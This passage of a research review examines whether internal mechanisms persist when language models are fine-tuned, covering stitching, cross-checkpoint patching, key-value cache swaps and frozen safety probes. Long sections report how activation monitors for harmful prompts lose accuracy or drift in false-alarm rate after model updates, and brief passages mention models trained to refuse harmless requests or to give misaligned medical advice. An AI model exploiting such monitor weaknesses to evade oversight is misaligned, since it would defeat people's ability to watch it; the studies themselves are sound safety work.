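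Role tests measure what each component does. Chhabra and colleagues plotted how strongly a head attends to each name against how much its output raises that name's score. A head that copies the right name has high values on both. Fine-tuning made the original copying heads more selective and stronger. It also turned a backup head, which normally takes over only when the main ones are disabled, into a regular copying head. That head's contribution to the answer rose from 0.4 to 1.8. A node comparison would miss this change because the head is in the circuit both before and after fine-tuning.

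Pandere and colleagues studied what happens when a prompt contradicts a fact the model has learned, such as which sport an athlete plays. Instruction tuning made the models much less likely to believe a bare false statement. In Gemma 3 4B, the share of such prompts on which the model followed the false statement fell from 87% to 37%. They scored each head by whether it pushed towards the prompt's answer or the remembered one:

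role = (pull to prompt − pull to memory) / (|pull to prompt| + |pull to memory|).

Only two or three heads in each family changed which answer they favoured. Disabling the five heads that most strongly favoured the prompt's answer lowered Gemma's rate by 83 points before tuning and 34 points after it. Relative to the starting rates, these are falls of 95% and 92%, so nearly all of the effect still depended on the same heads. In the Llama model, the relative falls were 46% and 38%. This is good evidence that the heads kept their role, though the score measures only which answer a head favours, not how the head computes it.

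A stricter test is to intervene on the information a component is supposed to carry. Senthil Kumar trained models to perform a task through as few edges as possible while still matching their original outputs. The resulting circuits averaged about an eighth the size of those EAP-IG found in the original models, yet the median circuit gave the same answer as its original model 96.5% of the time. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, certain heads are known to signal which name is repeated. Exchanging that signal between prompts flipped the answer as predicted in 93.0% of cases in the condensed circuit, compared with 64.5% in the original model. The signal evidently still controlled the answer, and more strongly than before. This test comes closer than any overlap score to the definition of mechanism persistence, which requires the two computations to respond alike to interventions.

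### Refusal after different kinds of post-training

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, asked whether the post-training method changes how a model computes a refusal. They trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B to refuse harmful requests in three ways: ordinary SFT, SFT on examples that reason about safety before answering, and ORPO, a form of preference training. They then patched activations between 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, first by layer and then by component within the five most important layers.

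In Llama, one attention head worked against refusal in all three versions, with an effect of −0.33 after SFT, −0.20 after reasoning SFT and −0.15 after ORPO. After reasoning SFT, a late MLP had the largest effect, +0.90. In Gemma, SFT and ORPO both spread the effect fairly evenly over many components (+0.24 to +0.47 each), while reasoning SFT concentrated it in a few MLPs. In Qwen, MLPs dominated after all three methods. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that reasoning SFT produces a distinct kind of refusal circuit in all three models.

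The evidence for a common circuit type is weak. The most influential MLP after reasoning SFT promotes refusal in Llama but suppresses it in Gemma and Qwen. Some component rankings are also unstable. Resampling the prompts gave a rank correlation for Gemma of 0.93 after reasoning SFT, but only 0.45 after SFT and 0.39 after ORPO. Such low correlations are expected if many components have nearly equal effects. Differences between Gemma's SFT and ORPO rankings are therefore little evidence that the circuits differ.

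It is also hard to be sure that the training method caused the differences. ORPO needed pairs of good and bad answers, so it used a separate set of 11,179 prompts instead of the 20,000 used for SFT. The models also behaved differently after training. On one set of attacks, Gemma gave harmful answers 31.0% of the time after SFT, 7.9% after reasoning SFT and never after ORPO. Every model was trained with the same random seed, so there is no estimate of how much two runs of the same method would differ.

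## Exchanging parts between checkpoints

Researchers can also build a hybrid that runs partly on one checkpoint and partly on the other, and see which checkpoint it behaves like. There are three main ways to do this:

- Model stitching runs the first ℓ layers of one checkpoint and passes the residual stream on to the remaining layers of the other.
- Cross-model activation patching runs both checkpoints on the same prompt and replaces chosen internal states in one, the recipient, with those from the other, the donor. Ordinary patching changes the prompt and keeps the model the same.
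- Key-value cache exchange uses the store that a transformer keeps while it writes. For every earlier token, the store holds the keys and values through which attention heads find and read that token. One checkpoint generates text while reading the other's store.

Stitching after layer ℓ is the same operation as patching the whole residual stream at every position there, as Laubrock points out, so agreement between the two isn't independent confirmation. He measures an exchange by the share of the difference that it transfers:

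share = (hybrid − recipient) / (donor − recipient).

A share of 0 means that the hybrid behaves like the recipient, and a share of 1 means that it behaves like the donor.

In the toy network, one can exchange the hidden state and the readout:

| Version | Original hidden state, later readout | Later hidden state, original readout | Does the computation persist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change A: swap coordinates and readout | x2 | x2 | Yes |
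| Change B: read the other coordinate | x2 | x1 | No |
| Change C: enlarge the unread coordinate | x1 | x1 | Yes |

CKA and probes miss change B because they use only the hidden state, whereas the hybrids use the network's own readouts. For change B, a hybrid's output depends only on which readout it has, so the exchange detects the change and locates it in the readout, unless x1 and x2 are always equal. Change A causes a false alarm because both hybrids return x2, which neither complete network does.

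### Why checkpoints need no trained connector

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching, or joining half of one network to half of another, in 2015. They used separately trained image networks, whose internal coordinates are unrelated, so they trained a small linear layer to translate between the two halves. Checkpoints of the same model usually don't need this layer, because the later checkpoint inherits its coordinates from the earlier one. Laubrock combined parts of base and SFT checkpoints, and all the resulting hybrids still predicted ordinary text fluently.

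A trained connector can also be misleading. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, compare two ways of fitting a connector T between the lower half of network f and the upper half of network g:

task-loss matching: choose T to minimise the error of g_upper(T(f_lower(x))) on the task

direct matching: choose T to minimise ‖T(f_lower(x)) − g_lower(x)‖.

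In one experiment, researchers used a connector to stitch layers of small image classifiers to other layers of the same network. Each layer should be most compatible with itself, but with task-loss matching this held for only 64% of layers in one architecture and 24% in another, compared with 100% for direct matching in both. Task-loss training had started from the direct match, which for a layer joined to itself means no change, and had moved away from it to gain accuracy. In most cases, a detector could almost perfectly distinguish the connector's output from the receiving layer's normal activations, even though that output led to the right answers.

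Failure is more informative than success, because if even a connector trained on the task can't make two halves work together, the halves are probably incompatible. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests stitching from a randomly initialised network to estimate how much the connector learns by itself.

In the toy network, task-loss matching would miss change B. It would swap the coordinates before the new readout, so the hybrid would still return x1. Direct matching would swap the coordinates for A but not for B, which gives the correct result for both.

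### Entity tracking in Llama-7B

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) is an early example of cross-model patching. Its prompts list the contents of seven boxes, such as "The apple is in Box F", and end with an unfinished sentence like "Box F contains the". The paper compares Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions. Two of these, Goat and FLoat, were fine-tuned only on arithmetic but were much better at the task than Llama-7B.

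They found a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B and ran the same heads, with the others disabled, in each fine-tuned model:

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, Llama's circuit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, low-rank adapters | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

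Guessing would give 14%, and random circuits of the same size scored 1% or less. The heads also kept their roles, with some transmitting the position of the right object in the list and others using that position to fetch the object.

Prakash and colleagues then copied attention head outputs from Goat and FLoat into Llama on the same prompts. Copying the fetching heads raised Llama's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models, and copying the position-transmitting heads produced a substantial part of that gain. They concluded that fine-tuning had strengthened the existing mechanism instead of replacing it.

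The exchange is weaker evidence for this than the role tests. The fetching heads write the answer almost directly into the output, so copying what they write would carry over any improvement made earlier in the network, including one from a new computation. The original circuit also fell 9 or 10 points short in Goat and FLoat. When Prakash and colleagues searched for circuits in those models separately, they found 175 heads, which included most of the original ones. The MLPs stayed active throughout, so the experiment provides little evidence about changes in them. It also covers only one task and three fine-tuned models.

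Later work supports the idea that fine-tuning strengthens existing circuits in some cases. Chhabra and colleagues patched attention patterns, which determine how heavily each head weights each token, from a fine-tuned GPT-2 into the original. The heads in the original circuit then performed their functions better.

### Late layers that depend on earlier changes

Other results show that a change in one part of a network may work only together with a change elsewhere. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, runs all four combinations of lower and upper layers from a base model B and its descendant D. Let Y(lower, upper) be the score for the token D prefers minus the score for the token B prefers, measured where their answers first diverge. The effect of replacing the upper layers is

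Δ_B = Y(B, D) − Y(B, B) after the base model's lower layers

Δ_D = Y(D, D) − Y(D, B) after the descendant's lower layers,

and the interaction is C = Δ_D − Δ_B. If C is near zero, the new upper layers work about as well on the base model's states as on their own.

Across five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the tuned upper layers added 0.76 to the score difference when they received the base model's states and 2.44 when they received the tuned model's own. More than two-thirds of their effect therefore depended on changes in the lower layers. On mathematics prompts, the upper layers of OpenMath2, a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on mathematics, added 3.43 with base states and 3.28 with the model's own, so the effect of a large change in the upper layers evidently need not depend on changes in the lower ones.

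The interaction also grew along one series of post-training stages, from 0.46 after SFT to 1.73 after DPO and 2.20 at the end. Zhou warns against attributing these increases to the training methods, because the stages also differ in their data.

Models trained on identical target answers can develop different internal arrangements. Zhou trained models to answer in four formats, such as JSON, and varied only whether the prompt requested the format in ordinary words or through invented codes like "::DAX::". The codes raised the interaction by an average of 5.56 in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama 3.1 8B, and the rise appeared in all six pairs of runs. One plausible reason is that the lower layers could already process the ordinary instructions but had to learn the codes.

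A positive interaction doesn't by itself mean the mechanism is new. Change A also produces one, because each readout works only with its own hidden state. Zhou tested for this kind of recoding by fitting the best rotation between the two models' states on half the prompts and applying it to the rest. The average interaction was 1.609 without the rotation and 1.615 with it, so a simple rotation of coordinates can't explain the interaction.

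Reinforcement learning can also bring an existing mechanism back into use. Qwen3-8B can answer with or without long written reasoning, depending on a few tokens in the prompt. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained the model on mathematics with the reasoning mode turned off. Accuracy on competition problems rose from 17% to 43%, compared with 74% for the original model in reasoning mode.

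The researchers used only the original model to identify eight directions at each layer that separate the two modes. During generation, they replaced the trained model's activity along those directions with the original model's activity on the same tokens. This removed 75% of the gain, and the reverse exchange gave the original model a considerable part of that gain. Most of the improvement therefore seems to depend on a state that the model could already enter before training.

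### A change in how the model reads a text

Laubrock's study of six model families makes the most detailed use of exchanges between training stages. As described earlier, probes distinguished human-written from AI-written German texts much better than the models' own answers did. On identical prompts, post-training lowered the answers' sensitivity (d′) by 0.34 on average across the families (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56), and sensitivity fell in 14 of 18 comparisons. Rewording the prompts gave a similar average drop but often changed the individual results.

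Public checkpoints from each stage show that this fall usually happens during SFT. On textbook summaries, OLMo 2 went from −0.12 to −0.50 after SFT and ended at −0.44. Apertus 1.5, an open model with 8 billion weights, went from 0.43 to −0.04 and stayed there. Exceptions include an OLMo 3 model whose judgments of chat messages worsened only during DPO.

Laubrock then stitched the base and SFT checkpoints together, with these d′ scores on the textbook summaries:

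| Model | Base | SFT | Base layers below, SFT above | SFT layers below, base above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 | 0.43 | −0.04 | 0.59 (first 8 layers) | −0.50 (first 8 layers) |
| OLMo 2 | −0.12 | −0.50 | −0.01 (first 16 layers) | −0.48 (first 6 layers) |

Both models have 32 layers. The hybrids matched the model that supplied their lower layers, so SFT must have changed more than how the last layers turn information into an answer. The result was less clear on chat messages, where the first 16 SFT layers were enough to produce the change but the first 8 were not.

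Early layers process the whole prompt, so stitching can't show whether SFT changed how the model represents the text or how it uses the text to answer the question. Laubrock separated the two possibilities by patching different positions. At layer 16, replacing the Apertus SFT model's states for the text with the base model's had little effect (d′ was −0.11). Replacing its states for the question and answer cue that follow the text restored d′ to 0.41. The reverse exchange lowered the base model's d′ from 0.43 to −0.42. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern.

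The readout therefore changed in how later positions use the text, and this change begins well before the last layers. CKA between the base and SFT checkpoints was at least 0.97 at the text positions and often much lower where the answer forms. However, a low score there could not have shown that this difference altered the judgment.

Patching at layer 16 can miss changes in how the text is represented, because by then the later positions have already received information from the recipient's own version of the text. Laubrock therefore repeated the exchange at 12 depths. The text states never transferred the difference in OLMo 2, but in Apertus they carried roughly a quarter to two-thirds of it at some lower layers, so the representation of the text had changed there as well.

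### Negated statements

SFT had the opposite effect on the negated statements described earlier. It raised OLMo 2's d′ from 0.80 to 3.36 and Apertus's from −0.88 to 4.54, the highest measurable value.

Stitching located this repair mainly in layers 9 to 16. In the four models that Laubrock traced, the states after the statement carried all or nearly all of the repair from about the middle of the network onward. The models differed in earlier layers. In OLMo 2, the SFT model's states for the statement itself transferred 82% of the repair at layer 12, even though every later layer came from the base model. In Apertus, the corresponding states never transferred more than 23%.

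For OLMo 2, then, the repair was largely a change in the representation passed to the upper layers, and the base model's upper layers could already use the improved version. The result was the same when the statement came before the question, so the model was encoding negation differently even before the task appeared in the prompt. A probe at the end of the prompt would not distinguish this from a changed readout, because it decodes the truth perfectly in both cases.

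Laubrock also tested whether training data can set the direction of a readout. He fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, either alone or with about 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of human and AI-written news. The added judgments raised d′ on the textbook summaries from −0.12 to 1.39 but lowered it on chat messages from 0.04 to −0.58. Signs of AI authorship in news evidently suggested human authorship in chats. Probes on the chats performed about as well as before, so the model had kept the information but learned to use it differently.

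### Exchanging the key-value cache

In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) ask whether a fine-tuned behaviour arises while the model reads the prompt or while it writes the answer. They used low-rank adapters to fine-tune three models with 4 to 8 billion weights on 12 tasks, then swapped key-value caches between the fine-tuned and original models in both directions. Each swap covered every prompt token but the last, the whole prompt, or the prompt and the answer.

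The exchange can be run in both directions. The fine-tuned model's cache is sufficient for the behaviour if the original model shows the behaviour when it reads that cache, and the fine-tuned model relies on that cache if it loses the behaviour when it reads the original model's cache instead.

For habits such as always answering in German or refusing harmless requests, the fine-tuned cache was usually both sufficient and necessary to produce the behavior. Broader dispositions also largely transferred. A version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers to 7.2% of test prompts. The original model gave none on its own, but gave misaligned answers to 4.8% when it read the fine-tuned cache throughout. Skills such as extracting data into JSON mostly required the fine-tuned weights, although converting spelling to pronunciation partly transferred.

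Most of the effect came from a few tokens, especially those in the system prompt and chat template, which were the same in every training example. The last prompt token mattered most for dispositions. This fits Laubrock's finding that the change is located after the text, although his prompts had no chat template.

When a behaviour transfers through the cache, the original model's weights must already be able to produce it, given the right internal state. Loos and Eberle suggest that in these cases fine-tuning acts like a learned steering signal written into the prompt. This may not hold for higher learning rates or full fine-tuning, where the fine-tuned models relied less on their own cache.

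Exchanging a cache or patching activations shows where a difference takes effect, which may not be where it originates. *Weight Patching* (2026) makes this distinction and exchanges weights to look for the source.

### States that neither model produces

A hybrid of two checkpoints may behave oddly just because its upper layers receive activations that their original lower layers might never produce. Its behaviour may therefore reveal little about either checkpoint.

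Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that interventions can easily produce unnatural states even within one model. Suppose a model's natural states fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from the state (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc, at distance r√2 from the centre. They found divergence from natural states in three common kinds of intervention. This divergence is harmless if later layers ignore it, but it can activate pathways that the model doesn't normally use, which may even produce the expected answer.

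Exchanging whole states avoids mixing coordinates in this way, but a state that is natural for the donor may still be unnatural for the recipient. Laubrock's hybrids show signs of this mismatch. An Apertus hybrid with SFT layers below and base layers above scored −0.50, worse than either parent, while one with only its first layer from the SFT model scored 0.73, better than either. On this task, 6 of 18 Apertus hybrids and 4 of 18 OLMo 2 hybrids scored reliably outside their parents' range.

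As a control, Laubrock tested hybrids of the same checkpoints on simple factual statements, where SFT had hardly affected the models' judgments. No hybrid's d′ was more than 0.08 outside its parents' range, so stitching doesn't disrupt judgment in general. But the models judged these statements well, while their authorship judgments were near chance, so a small disturbance could reorder the texts. A fairer control would use another near-chance judgment that SFT hadn't changed, but he did not run one.

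Other checks test for more specific problems. When Zhou patched a model's own states back into it, the output did not change, so the procedure added no error. The average interaction stayed positive wherever he joined the layers, from 40% of the model's depth to the final block, and it barely changed when he used the base model's output layer instead of the descendant's. Loos and Eberle checked for incoherent text and found little, except on a sentence-parsing task when fine-tuned models read the original cache throughout. In that case, 17% to 41% of the answers fell into repetitive loops, so the loss of the skill may be partly due to the hybrid not working properly.

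None of these checks shows that the hybrid's states are natural. A patch that exchanges a few directions, like the one in the study of Qwen3's reasoning mode, may also succeed through a normally dormant pathway. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) recounts that Makelov and colleagues showed this can happen, while others dispute how often it does in practice.

A more direct test is to measure how far a patched state lies from the recipient's usual ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, uses the Mahalanobis distance

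D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)),

where a is the patched activation, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the natural ones. By default it flags any state with D above 2. That cut-off looks too strict for whole activation vectors, because normally distributed vectors with d dimensions typically have a D of about √d, or 64 for 4,096 dimensions. The distances of the recipient's own activations on new prompts would be a better standard.

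## Applying a frozen probe to a later checkpoint

Testing with a probe takes less work than testing with a hybrid, because it doesn't require running one checkpoint on another's internal states. Researchers train a linear probe on the earlier checkpoint, freeze it, and apply it to the later checkpoint's activations on the same prompts. The result matters in practice because some developers use probes to flag harmful requests and would like to keep the same probe when they update the model.

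### Three versions of one probe

A linear probe gives each prompt x the score

s(x) = w · z(x) + b,

where z(x) is the standardised activation vector, with each coordinate's mean subtracted and the result divided by its standard deviation. A frozen probe normally keeps the earlier checkpoint's means and standard deviations as well as w and b. The usual measure of success is AUC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1.

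If the frozen probe does badly, there are two ways to find out why. Realignment runs both checkpoints on unlabelled prompts and fits a linear map A from the later activations back to the earlier ones, like direct matching in stitching. The frozen probe then scores the mapped activations. Retraining discards the old probe and fits a new one to the later checkpoint with labelled examples. Together, the three scores suggest what happened to the information:

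| Frozen | Realigned | Retrained | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | The information stayed in place |
| Low | High | High | It moved, and a linear map recovers it |
| Low | Low | High | It is still decodable, but from different cues or after a change the map cannot undo |
| Low | Low | Low | It is no longer linearly decodable |

If A, the matrix that maps later activations to earlier ones, is unrestricted, realignment amounts to fitting a new linear probe that predicts the old probe's scores from the later activations. A successful realignment therefore doesn't show that the whole activation space merely rotated. Restricting A to rotations and reflections, as in the Procrustes method, gives a stricter test.

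A low score for the retrained probe may only mean that it had too few labels. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on 20 base models with between 32 and a million labels each. A probe for judging factual statements needed about 8,200 labels to get halfway from chance to its best performance on a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion weights, but only about 240 on the version with 72 billion.

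Suppose a probe trained on the original version of the toy network detects whether x1 is positive by reading the first hidden coordinate.

| Version | Frozen AUC | Realigned AUC | Retrained AUC | Does the computation persist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change A: swap coordinates and readout | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Change B: read the other coordinate | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Change C: enlarge the unread coordinate | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |

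The frozen probe fails on A even though A preserves the computation, and it passes B even though B changes the computation. Realignment fixes the error on A. None of the three versions can detect the change in B, because the probe substitutes its own readout for the network's.

### Four monitors and twelve updates

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) reports the largest test of all three conditions. Duan trained probes on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to detect harmful prompts, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that a model should refuse, then applied twelve updates to the models. Five were forms of quantisation, which stores the weights or activations with fewer bits. The other seven used low-rank adapters trained on general instructions, safety data or the removal of personal information.

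The experiment had 2,520 cells, each a combination of model, monitor, update, layer and random sample of the probe's training data. Duan counted a fall in AUC of at least 0.05 as a large drop.

| Update | Cells | Large drops | AUC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 840 | 1.9% | 0% |
| Adapter kept separate | 720 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| Adapter merged into the weights | 720 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
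| Adapter trained on a quantised model | 240 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

Rounding a whole model to coarser values harmed the probes much less than training a small adapter did. This held in both models, but the cells are far from independent. Merging an adapter into the weights gives almost the same network as keeping it separate, and the two conditions failed in nearly the same cells (a Jaccard overlap of 0.98). The 1,680 fine-tuned cells therefore come from only four adapters per model, each read at six layers with five versions of each probe.

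Large drops were also more common for some probe targets than others, affecting 57% of cells for personal information, 36% for harmfulness, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for refusal. Part of the damage to the personal-information probe may come from the choice of updates, since one of the training datasets taught the models to rewrite that kind of text. But safety training did little damage to the refusal probe, so training a behaviour doesn't necessarily disturb the probe for it.

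Most of the information the frozen probes lost was still present but had moved. In 42 cells that Duan checked, new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. He also tested realignment on another 216 cells, and it repaired all 111 that needed it. He counted a cell as repaired if realignment recovered half the lost AUC or brought it back above 0.70, which is a fairly lenient standard, but the recoveries were often much better. For personal information, the frozen probe had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUC, and realignment brought it to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Random rotations, and maps fitted to mismatched pairs of prompts, made the scores much worse.

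### Large rotations with little loss

Tsatsos (2026) reported better results for frozen probes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. He trained probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion weights to detect unsafe requests, then applied each probe to two models derived from its base model. One was the developer's instruction-tuned model, and the other was a reasoning model distilled by SFT on 800,000 examples that DeepSeek-R1 had helped to produce.

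The prompts came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests that deliberately share alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" Tsatsos always tested a probe on types of prompt left out of its training data. The probe's AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 from the base model to its successors. On prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench, the change was between −0.015 and +0.053.

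The activations had nevertheless changed considerably. For each model, Tsatsos computed a safety direction, the mean activation on unsafe prompts minus the mean on safe ones. This direction had rotated by 30° to 35° in the distilled models and 17° to 34° in the instruction-tuned ones. The angle did not predict how well the probe transferred.

A rotation of 35° does only modest damage to a frozen probe. If the two classes form equally round clouds and the only change is a rotation by an angle θ, the probe keeps cos θ of the separation between them, which is 82% at 35°. An AUC of 0.93 would fall only to about 0.89. The probes on the distilled models did better, keeping 88% to 98% of the separation that a new probe could find. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation was at right angles to the probe's weight vector, where it cannot affect the score.

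He also tested whether the safety direction had rotated unusually far. He built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, including 35 ways of splitting the prompt groups in half and simple properties such as prompt length. Under distillation, most of the controls rotated about as far as the safety direction, and the prompt-length direction rotated further in every family. A rotation of 30° to 35° is therefore no evidence that distillation affected the representation of safety in particular.

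The choice of reference can even reverse the sign of the effect. In Qwen2.5-14B, the frozen probe's AUC was 0.899 on the base model and 0.926 on the instruction-tuned one, an apparent gain of 0.027. But a new probe trained on the instruction-tuned model reached 0.951, which puts the frozen probe 0.025 behind. The later checkpoint's activations had become easier to classify, and the frozen probe captured only part of the improvement.

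### Controls for the wording

A probe may transfer because it relies on the prompt's wording. Both checkpoints receive the same tokens, and information about wording could survive almost any change to later computation. A text-only classifier is therefore an important control.

On XSTest, the probes on the base models reached AUCs of 0.878 to 0.931. Tsatsos's best text-only classifier, which used short sequences of characters, reached 0.728, so the probes clearly detected more than alarming words. On OR-Bench, the probes scored 0.669 to 0.840 and the text classifier 0.640, a difference of only 0.03 for one model. At their default threshold, the base models' probes also flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts, so part of what transferred was evidently a response to prompts that only sound harmful.

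For the short chat messages in Laubrock's authorship task, a classifier based on word frequencies reached a d′ of 1.73, higher than the probes' median of 1.35. The wording that indicates authorship can also differ between datasets. Probes trained on newspaper articles ranked the chat messages the wrong way round in Gemma 3 and Qwen3, with a median d′ of about −0.5, although neither model had changed. Testing a frozen probe on new text at a later checkpoint therefore mixes the effect of the new dataset with the effect of the new checkpoint.

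Wu and Wei reduce the problem by building pairs of examples that differ only in the words that decide the label. In one pair, the first example says a man served in the United States Army and the second says he served in the United States Marine Corps. Another disadvantage of easy datasets is that every probe scores near its maximum. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) proposes also measuring a probe's robustness, because it can change while accuracy stays flat.

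### Reconciling the two results

Duan and Tsatsos differ in almost every part of the design:

| | Duan | Tsatsos |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Instruction-tuned | Base |
| Training | Low-rank adapters | Distillation or full instruction tuning |
| Prompt format | Chat template | Raw text |
| Activations | Final token only | Average of the last eight tokens |
| Layers | Six fixed layers | Best layer for the earlier model |
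| Target | Four monitors | Unsafe requests |

The probes' targets explain some of the disagreement. The two studies' results are fairly close on XSTest, which both used. Duan's refusal probe, which used this dataset, was by far his most stable, with a median AUC change of −0.005 over all updates. The comparison isn't exact, because Duan's probe started at 0.993, so moderate damage would be harder to detect in it than in Tsatsos's probe, which had to classify unfamiliar types of prompt.

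Token position probably matters too. Laubrock trained probes on base models and tested them on the final checkpoints, and vice versa, in six model families. He measured the loss in d′ relative to a probe trained and tested on the same checkpoint. For authorship, the mean loss was at most 0.15 at any depth when he averaged the activations over the text. At the last prompt position, where the answer forms, the loss was between 0.7 and 1.9 in the upper third of the network.

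The small loss over the text is convincing mainly for the chat messages. On the textbook summaries, the probes had the highest measurable score in 89% of cases, so a moderate disturbance might not have shown up. Scores on the chats had room to fall, and the largest loss in any model was 0.16.

Newly trained probes at the last position were also weaker after post-training than before it in four of the six families, on at least one set of texts. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, d′ on the textbook summaries fell by 0.90. Some of the information at that position had moved, and some could no longer be read linearly.

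Duan's probes used the last token of a chat-formatted prompt, which is usually part of the template, while Tsatsos averaged over tokens of the request. Laubrock's finding suggests a larger loss for Duan's probes. But that finding could reflect token position, pooling, or both, because Laubrock compared an average over many tokens with a single token.

Layer choice looks less important. Tsatsos repeated the comparison at every layer with a simpler probe, and the worst loss was 0.030.

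The effect of the training method is still untested. No one has applied Tsatsos's probes to Duan's adapters, or read the activations of Tsatsos's successors at the final token of a chat prompt. Duan reports no rotation angles, so it isn't clear which updates changed the activations more. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained nine adapters on Mistral-7B and averaged the activations over all tokens. The median AUC change was about −0.009, compared with −0.037 for Duan's adapters. Pooling could explain the smaller drop, but the model, data and amount of training also differed, and Shire and Kim don't explain it.

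### Stable rankings and drifting thresholds

AUC depends only on the order of the probe's scores, so it can stay the same at a later checkpoint even if many scores cross the threshold above which a monitor raises an alarm.

Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If training then raises every score by 1, for harmful and harmless prompts alike, the threshold flags about 9% of the harmless prompts. The AUC is exactly the same as before. More generally,

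false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ((T − μ) / σ),

where T is the threshold, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the harmless prompts' scores, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. A wider spread raises the rate as well. In the toy network, a probe that reads x2 still ranks every input perfectly after change C, but the share above a threshold of 2.33 rises from 1% to 32%.

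Shire and Kim made 18 measurements of this drift across 16 updates between public checkpoints, testing two of the updates on two datasets. They trained a probe for harmful prompts on the earlier checkpoint, set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and froze both. The false alarm rate rose most between the Mistral-7B base model and its instruction-tuned version, from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUC fell only from 0.9170 to 0.9112. The probe also caught 79% of harmful prompts instead of 40%, so most scores had moved upwards together.

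The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 measurements. In another, it fell by about 95%, and the share of harmful prompts the probe caught dropped from 74% to 37%. AUC never changed by more than 0.0058, and no measurement met Duan's criteria for a failing probe. Between Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, the false-alarm rate roughly tripled even though CKA, which measures activation similarity, was at least 0.993 in every layer.

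Changes in the mean and spread of the harmless scores explain most of the change in the false-alarm rate. In the second group of updates, they reproduced that change to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of all 63 cases and in 77% of the 22 cases where the rate had clearly moved. A uniform shift alone reproduced it equally closely in 73% and 41% of those cases, respectively.

Realignment doesn't reliably fix the threshold. With an unrestricted linear map, the false-alarm rate stayed more than a factor of 1.5 from its target in all nine groups that Shire and Kim tested, even though AUC remained high. Rotations did better but still missed the target in three to six of the nine. Recomputing the threshold from the later checkpoint's scores on stored harmless prompts returned the rate to 0.98–1.02 times its target.

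The drift depended on the subject of the training data. Training an adapter for 25 steps on general instructions raised the false-alarm rate to at most 1.6 times its target in any layer, while 25 steps on safety data from PKU-SafeRLHF raised it to 21 times the target in the worst layer. Each dataset had only one training run, but the difference also appeared after 100 and 400 steps. The difference suggests that safety training moved harmless prompts towards the side that the probe classifies as harmful.

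Threshold drift can matter inside the network too. A ReLU neuron with a fixed bias is active only when its input exceeds a threshold, so a uniform shift that doesn't change a probe's AUC can switch neurons on or off.

### From one training stage to the next

Shire and Kim also followed the post-training stages of OLMo 2 7B and of Tülu 3, a post-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B. For each stage, they trained the probe on the checkpoint just before it.

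| Step | False alarms, relative to before | Harmful prompts caught | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, base to SFT | 5.87 times | 71% to 90% | 0.973 to 0.976 |
| OLMo 2, SFT to DPO | 1.05 times | 83% to 84% | 0.986 to 0.986 |
| OLMo 2, DPO to final | 1.06 times | 83% to 84% | 0.986 to 0.986 |
| Tülu 3, SFT to DPO | 0.78 times | 83% to 78% | 0.987 to 0.986 |
| Tülu 3, DPO to final | 0.91 times | 83% to 81% | 0.987 to 0.987 |

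The step from base model to SFT stands out, but training may not be the only cause. The OLMo 2 base model received raw text, while the SFT model received the same prompts in its chat template. The result also depends on position. When Shire and Kim used activations from only the last position of the formatted prompt, the false-alarm rate stayed within a factor of two, but AUC fell by almost 0.048, close to Duan's cut-off for a large drop. They also chose the layer again for that test, so position isn't the only difference between the two results.

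SFT also caused most of the drift in *Fighting the Drift*, an anonymous study summarised by Shire and Kim. The study applied frozen probes to successive training stages of OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3-4B, and most of the gap between frozen and retrained probes appeared after SFT. Realignment closed much of this gap but sometimes made the probe worse. A second anonymous study, *The Base Case*, found that rankings stayed stable in OLMo 3 7B and Apertus 8B while thresholds drifted. Updates to a post-trained model moved the threshold less than updates to a base model.

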